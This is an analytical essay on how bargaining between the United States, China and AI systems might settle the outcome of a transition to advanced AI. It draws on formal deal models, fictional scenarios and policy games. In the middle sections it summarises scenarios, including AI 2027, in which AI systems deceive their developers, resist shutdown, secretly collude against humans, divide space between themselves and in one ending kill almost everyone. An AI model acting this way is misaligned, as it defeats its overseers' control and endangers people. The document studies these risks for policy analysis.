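Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in another chapter of the collection that fear alone could still provoke an attack. Fearon's argument could reduce this danger if governments found it convincing. But the argument mostly concerns conquest and military threats. A country could keep its territory and its missiles but lose most of its economic power, or become so divided by AI-made propaganda that its government could hardly act. Fearon considers that kind of subversion one of the larger risks.

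### Making a deal before the winner is known

Governments that fear how the transition to advanced AI will turn out can bargain over that risk while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares an early deal between great powers to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes.

In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each has an even chance of winning. Both have *logarithmic utility*, which means that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a scale where 1 unit scores 0 and 10,000 units score 4, the gamble scores 2 on average, the same as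 a certain 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000 units.

As one side becomes the likely winner, it demands more and there is less to gain from a deal. If p is one side's chance of winning, the amount left over after both have received the least they would accept is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other would accept | Left to divide |
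|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | About 3,980 | About 2.5 | About 6,020 |
| 95% | About 6,310 | About 1.6 | About 3,690 |
| 99% | About 9,120 | About 1.1 | About 880 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. Above that, a deal is still possible, but its terms would increasingly favor the stronger side.

Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the expected gains from a deal, though a country that is behind might hope its luck will change. Suppose the odds are 80–20 today, and a year of research is equally likely to move them to 95–5 or 65–35. A deal today would leave about 8,410 units to divide, compared with about 6,630 on average next year. The favourite has some reason to hold out, because its bargaining position would improve on average, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now. In theory,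 both should then prefer the earliest possible deal.

This result depends heavily on how each side values resources. If utility rose with the square root of resources, the even gamble would be worth about 2,550 units to each side, and a deal would leave about 4,900 units to divide, half as much as before. A government that valued the last unit as much as the first would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to share. Leaders who already expect more wealth than they can use may value resources roughly logarithmically, but an ideological movement, or an AI system that wants as much of something as possible, may not.

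A deal can be possible even if the two countries disagree about the odds, though Forethought assumes they agree. If each thought it had a 90% chance of winning, they would together demand about 7,960 units, well under the 10,000 available. If each put its chance at 95%, they would together demand about 12,620, and no deal would be possible.

### Would an early deal hold?

An early deal faces the same problem as the promises in Powell's model, since whichever side pulls ahead may decide to take everything.

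In Forethought's example, however, the temptation arises only when victory is nearly certain. A country with 5,000 units under the deal would score about 3.7 on the same scale. If it had a 90% chance of seizing everything but would fall to 1 unit if it failed, breaking the deal would score only 3.6. Cheating would score higher only if the chance of success were above about 92.5%. The other side can therefore protect the deal by keeping its rival unsure of success, even if it can't rule success out. Even a fairly distrustful country would prefer signing to racing, as long as it thought the chance that the other would cheat and leave it with 1 unit was below about 46%.

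Forethought suggests several ways to keep cheating unattractive. The two powers could grow in proportion, so that neither got far enough ahead to win by a sudden breach. Both would need to observe each other's capabilities and care enough about the future. Patell and Guest also list a deliberate balance of AI capabilities as one alternative to promises of restraint. But a state might secretly build what it needed to break away.

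They could also make shorter deals. An initial agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. With AI, though, the stronger side would get better terms at the review, which would undo much of the insurance. Both sides might also race to strengthen their positions before the review, and the original deal could collapse.

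Some other proposals rely on AI. Each power could put AI systems in charge of retaliating proportionately against breaches, or both could rely on a jointly designed AI enforcer, which Finnveden and colleagues also suggest. The two powers could also merge some functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, so that neither could easily manage alone. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture would work, but fairly unsure.

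These methods create a tradeoff over timing, because the gains from a deal are largest at the start, when nobody has tested the means of enforcing it. Suppose a deal this year would leave 9,800 units to divide but has only a 30% chance of holding, while a deal in three years would leave 6,020 and has an 80% chance. If a failed deal is worth nothing, the early one is worth about 2,900 on average and the later one about 4,800. Forethought's argument that earlier is better applies only if early and late deals would be equally reliable. Two governments might therefore do best to start work on verification now and sign once it is good enough, even though they would lose some of the gains by waiting.

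### The danger of deciding too early

Governments might also commit to terms that they later recognize as foolish, even given what they knew at the time. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that traded away its claim to resources in space might make the same mistake, and later generations could not earn it back if AI did all the work.

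Parties to smaller deals could protect themselves by limiting how much of their future resources they commit, perhaps to 10%, or by agreeing that a later AI system may cancel a deal it judges to have been badly conceived. But the loser could also use a cancellation clause as an excuse to escape a sensible deal. An expiry date is simpler for deals between great powers, but they would start racing again before renegotiation.

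Forethought recommends gradually allowing the most promising early deals. It considers power-sharing between great powers the most valuable kind of deal and the hardest to achieve. The case for such a deal is strongest if the alternative is one country taking nearly everything. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would prevent that, the example's figure of 1 unit for the loser is much too low. If the loser would still have 1,000 units, the even gamble would be worth about 3,160 units to each side, and there would be far less reason to accept the risks of deciding early.

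### A bargain settled before it begins

If AI systems do the bargaining, people may settle most of the outcome when they decide how those systems will negotiate. DiGiovanni models this possibility in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving AI.

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, dispute some resource, such as computing power. Each will follow a procedure that sets its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. A procedure can depend on the other side's procedure. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise, she would accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

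If Bob's procedure is to accept anything rather than fight, Alice takes everything. If Bob insists on half, they split the resource evenly, and if he insists on 70%, they fight. By the time the two systems exchange offers, their procedures already determine the outcome. Whoever designed Bob may have made the important decision years earlier.

The bargaining phase starts when each system knows which single procedure the other has committed to. When this happens depends on when the systems choose their procedures and can verify each other's choice, and it need not coincide with any outside deadline. Better tools for inspecting AI systems could start the phase sooner, while a system that kept its options open would delay it.

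Before then, each system can partly commit itself, for instance by refusing any share below 40% while leaving the rest open, or by handing later decisions to a successor with known principles. It can also open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments, and it can prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

Closing the channel can be a defence. If Bob knows that Alice is not listening, he gains nothing by trying to influence her with an early, greedy demand. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and the two may then make incompatible commitments, as in a commitment race. Conditional procedures could avoid this, because they let a system promise in advance to relax its demand if the other's proves incompatible. DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems will predict each other correctly or settle on a stable outcome, so they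 may still fight.

The model covers only two agents at a time and so does not explicitly account for reputation. It also assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni presents these as simplifications to relax later. Leaving out reputation could make early aggression look safer than it is. A developer that trained its system to insist on 70% of everything would still need customers, suppliers and permission from governments, and any of them might refuse to deal with it. A developer that committed early would still have most of these dealings ahead of it. But some developers might want a reputation for never backing down.

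### One moment or a series of choices?

A point of no return is not necessarily a decisive bargaining moment. Suppose a country can no longer influence the outcome once its share of the world's computing power falls below 20%, and its share falls from 40% to 15% in five steps of 5 percentage points. The fifth step is the point of no return, but the country gives up the same amount in every step. If it could have resisted at each one, no single step decided most of the outcome.

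In Powell's model, when both sides can see a large jump in power coming, they have to settle or fight in the last round before it. That round is the decisive moment, and it comes before either side has visibly won. If AI progress instead shifts power in small steps, there is no reason in the model to expect such a round.

Forethought's early deal would be a decisive bargain if it were a single treaty that permanently fixed the division of future resources, signed years before anyone knew who would have won without it. A series of 20-year agreements would instead leave later governments with real choices. The gains from a deal also decline gradually as the odds of winning change, so there would usually be no date on which waiting another month suddenly became disastrous.

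If AI systems do the negotiating, the timing of a decisive bargain depends on whether anyone can later change how they negotiate. A company's choice of system matters little if the company can retrain it next month. But a government may settle most of the outcome when it gives permanent control of its negotiations to a system nobody can alter. It would do so alone, without any encounter that the other side could recognize as a bargain. Many small choices by engineers, lawyers and ministers seem more likely than a single decisive one, because few organizations would knowingly give up all power to revise a new technology. A commitment race could change that by rewarding the first side to give up that power.

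Even a decisive bargain between states might not be the last one. Katzke and Futerman treat the dangers of racing to superintelligence as successive barriers, so a state that avoided war with its rivals would still have to keep control of its system and preserve democracy at home. A president, a company and a legislature could still dispute who commands the system after other countries have accepted the result. The legislature would have the most leverage while the project still needed public money, electricity and legal permission, probably well before the race is over.

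## What do written scenarios and policy exercises show?

Powell's and Fearon's models leave out most of what would happen before a bargain, such as elections, leaks and quarrels between companies. Scenario writers have to include these events, and players in policy games have to react to them.

A written scenario can show whether one version of events is coherent, and readers can criticise its steps one at a time, as Buterin did in his reply to *AI 2027*. A game can show how informed people act in such a scenario.

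Neither written scenarios nor policy exercises can show how likely the events they describe are. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true. But the chance of a decisive bargain could be much higher, because many other scenarios could also end in one.

### The two deals in AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The company shuts it down in one ending and keeps using it in the other. In both endings, the American and Chinese AI systems later make a deal.

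In one ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more trustworthy replacement. By February 2028, the replacement has given the president three options: hold back, race to defeat China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, partly because he thinks he could still make a deal if China went to war. A summit in June ends without an agreement. The Americans warn that China's system, DeepCent-2, is probably deceiving its owners, but the Chinese suspect a trick and won't let the Americans examine it.

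In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers a deal to the American system, Safer-4, without its owners' knowledge. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources in space. Safer-4's side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of those resources. DeepCent-2 gets the rest, including a few extra percent for letting the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty that the two systems wrote to hide the deal.

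Neither system trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal. Both countries then gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. *AI 2027* explains why cheating gets harder as the replacement proceeds. A country that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight that 30% of its own machines as well as all of its rival's. If each side has 100 units of computing power, the cheating country has 70 units against 130. When only 5% of the chips are new, it has 95 against 105, so the deal is weakest at the start.

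In the other ending, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. In November 2027, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. During 2028, China's DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 agree to support each other against humans. In 2029, the American and Chinese governments sign a treaty to replace both systems with Consensus-1, supposedly for everyone's benefit. The treaty is really a compromise between the two AI systems, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

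The treaty in this ending comes more than a year after people have lost control. The president's refusal in November is a better candidate for a decisive bargaining moment, but he treats it as a routine decision in a race he expects to win. Even a pause might not have been enough, because OpenBrain would still have needed to discover that Agent-5 was deceiving it.

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge over whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a choice that is not a bargain with a rival. Even in the happier ending, the treaty with China leaves open who controls the American systems. A small committee of officials and company leaders controls them in 2028 and may or may not give up that control. *AI 2027* suggests that the members would most likely have settled this privately among themselves that year.

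### Three AI systems and a three-way split

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, changes two of the assumptions in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. The scenario keeps the year 2027 to make comparison easier. That was the single year the group thought most likely for superhuman AI when it published *AI 2027*, but it is not the group's median forecast.

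By December, three systems matter. Elara-3 belongs to one of the American competitors and is loyal to its makers. Deep-2 works for China but has its own goals, and Agent-4 is its secret ally. Several earlier events give each of them something to bargain with:

| Event | Effect on bargaining power | Could anyone still reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-4, with its secret help | China catches up, and the two disloyal systems become allies | Yes, if China found out and stopped using both |
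| The United States shuts Agent-4 down | Agent-4 loses its American computing power and looks for other hosts | Yes |
| The United States gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3's owner | Elara-3 can overtake its rivals | Yes |
| Agent-4 makes itself available to anyone, and over a dozen governments use it | Agent-4 gains influence over their armed forces | Hardly, because nobody can recall every copy |
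| Iran attacks an American-owned data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war | A deal looks safer to the United States than carrying on | Partly |

After the attack, the United States strikes back but doesn't escalate further. Deep-2 and Agent-4 conclude that they probably can't provoke a war large enough to let them take over, so they contact Elara-3. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of the resources in space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

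The weaker side, Deep-2 and Agent-4, gets a surprisingly large 75% of space, even though shortly before the attack the two put their chance of taking over at only 10%. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Its opponents are much more willing to gamble.

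The explanation works, but only with fairly specific numbers. Suppose the American side has a 90% chance of winning a war and would be left with almost nothing if it lost. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example, it would refuse any share below about 40%. It would accept 25% only if its chance of winning were about 85%, or if it counted the destruction of a war as a large additional loss. Its opponents would accept much less than 75%, so another writer could have given them 20% without changing any earlier event. Elara-3's designers also decided a good deal of the outcome when they trained it to be cautious, much as Bob's designers do in DiGiovanni's model.

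The December talks come closest to a decisive bargaining moment, because a single encounter gives three quarters of space to AI systems with no interest in human welfare. But much of Agent-4's strength comes from earlier deals with more than a dozen governments. Each government could have refused, and one refusal would have changed little. Only a few people at the top of the American government know that the AI systems have made a deal to divide space, while everyone else sees an arms control treaty.

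The result also stays reversible for most of a year. Making enough chips for Consensus-1 takes nearly that long, so at first governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and watch for hidden data centres and weapons. The treaty could collapse at any time in this period, and Deep-2 and Agent-4 would then go back to trying to take over. The bargain becomes hard to reopen only towards the end of 2028, when Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

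In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo wrote that so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. But he took the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in the *tabletop exercises* his group runs, in which people play governments and other parties and respond to events. He also said he had not previously thought carefully about how two disloyal AI systems might cooperate after one country stole the other's model. Scenarios are useful for finding such possibilities, even if the story never happens.

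### RAND's crisis games

RAND has run hundreds of short crisis simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In an earlier count, RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, so the runs averaged about 13 players.

The players act as senior American officials advising the president. They discuss a crisis, hear what happens next, and recommend a response. All of them are on the American side, so they can recommend an offer to China but never find out whether a team playing China would accept it.

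Two Moonshots is the published game closest to a race for AGI. It had been run six times when *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government help.

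The players differed over what AGI would mean. Those who thought the first to get it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Each player's advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI.

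The players recognised that the moment might be decisive, but they had no agreed way to tell whether it was. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first, and to check the technical claims made by China and the company. Predd and colleagues' summary does not include how many players held each view, or how many thought the decisive moment had arrived.

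The other published results are even less direct evidence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game with about a week of imagined time between its two turns. It identifies working out who or what is responsible for an attack as one of the main needs. A government that can't do this may not know whom to threaten or bargain with. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) mostly lists capabilities the government should build and ways to use them. RAND's Breakwater game is about instability between the United States and China, but little seems to be public about what its players did.

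A simulation described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* had separate American and Chinese teams. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power, so they behaved much as Katzke and Futerman would expect. But this was one game with 12 players, and the moderator decided how much the export ban raised the risk of war.

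### The pull towards a climax

A story with one big confrontation is much easier to write and read than one with several hundred negotiations over ten years. Most of the 2026 scenario's roughly 6,000 words are about 2027. It covers the later overthrow of authoritarian governments and creation of a world government in a single sentence, although each would involve enormous power struggles. The treaty looks final partly because the detailed story stops soon after it.

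Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. This method gives some protection against choosing a climax first and inventing reasons for it afterwards. But a writer using it still has to choose between several plausible answers, and can easily choose the most interesting one.

The 2026 scenario's author is unusually open about such choices. He thought the treaty could plausibly either hold or collapse, and let it hold largely because that version was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but found problems with both. He was surprised to end up so close to the happier ending of *AI 2027*, and did not know whether he had found something real or just lacked imagination. He had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from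 *AI 2027*, and two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had helped him choose what happened. The two scenarios therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that the transition would end in a single grand bargain.

Scenario writers can avoid a sudden climax. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight possible futures, including one in which development is decentralized and America's rivals grow stronger. These futures mostly describe where the world might end up, so they don't need a turning point. *AI 2040*, the later plan for delaying superintelligence, would spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even that plan includes a deal among all the major powers to avoid a race.

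Games have a more practical constraint, which is the players' time. RAND's games take two hours. A Canadian exercise in 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, spent a full day on several scenarios, but even a day is short for a process that might take years. If players know which turn is the last, the game may be effectively one-shot even if the real situation would not be.

The designers also choose when the game begins. If a ten-year transition contained one month of crisis and 119 fairly quiet months, a game about the crisis month would probably be the most useful for training officials. A crisis in every run would then show only what the designers had chosen. The same applies to Kokotajlo's remark that grand treaties happen quite often in his exercises. Judging it would require knowing how often they happen, what the players were told about AI at the start, and whether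 they had read *AI 2027*.

Games could also make a decisive moment look less urgent than it would be. RAND's players could recommend finding out more about China's progress without losing anything themselves, but a real government that waited for better information might lose its last chance to bargain. In a game that ends after two hours, players may never see the consequences of delay.
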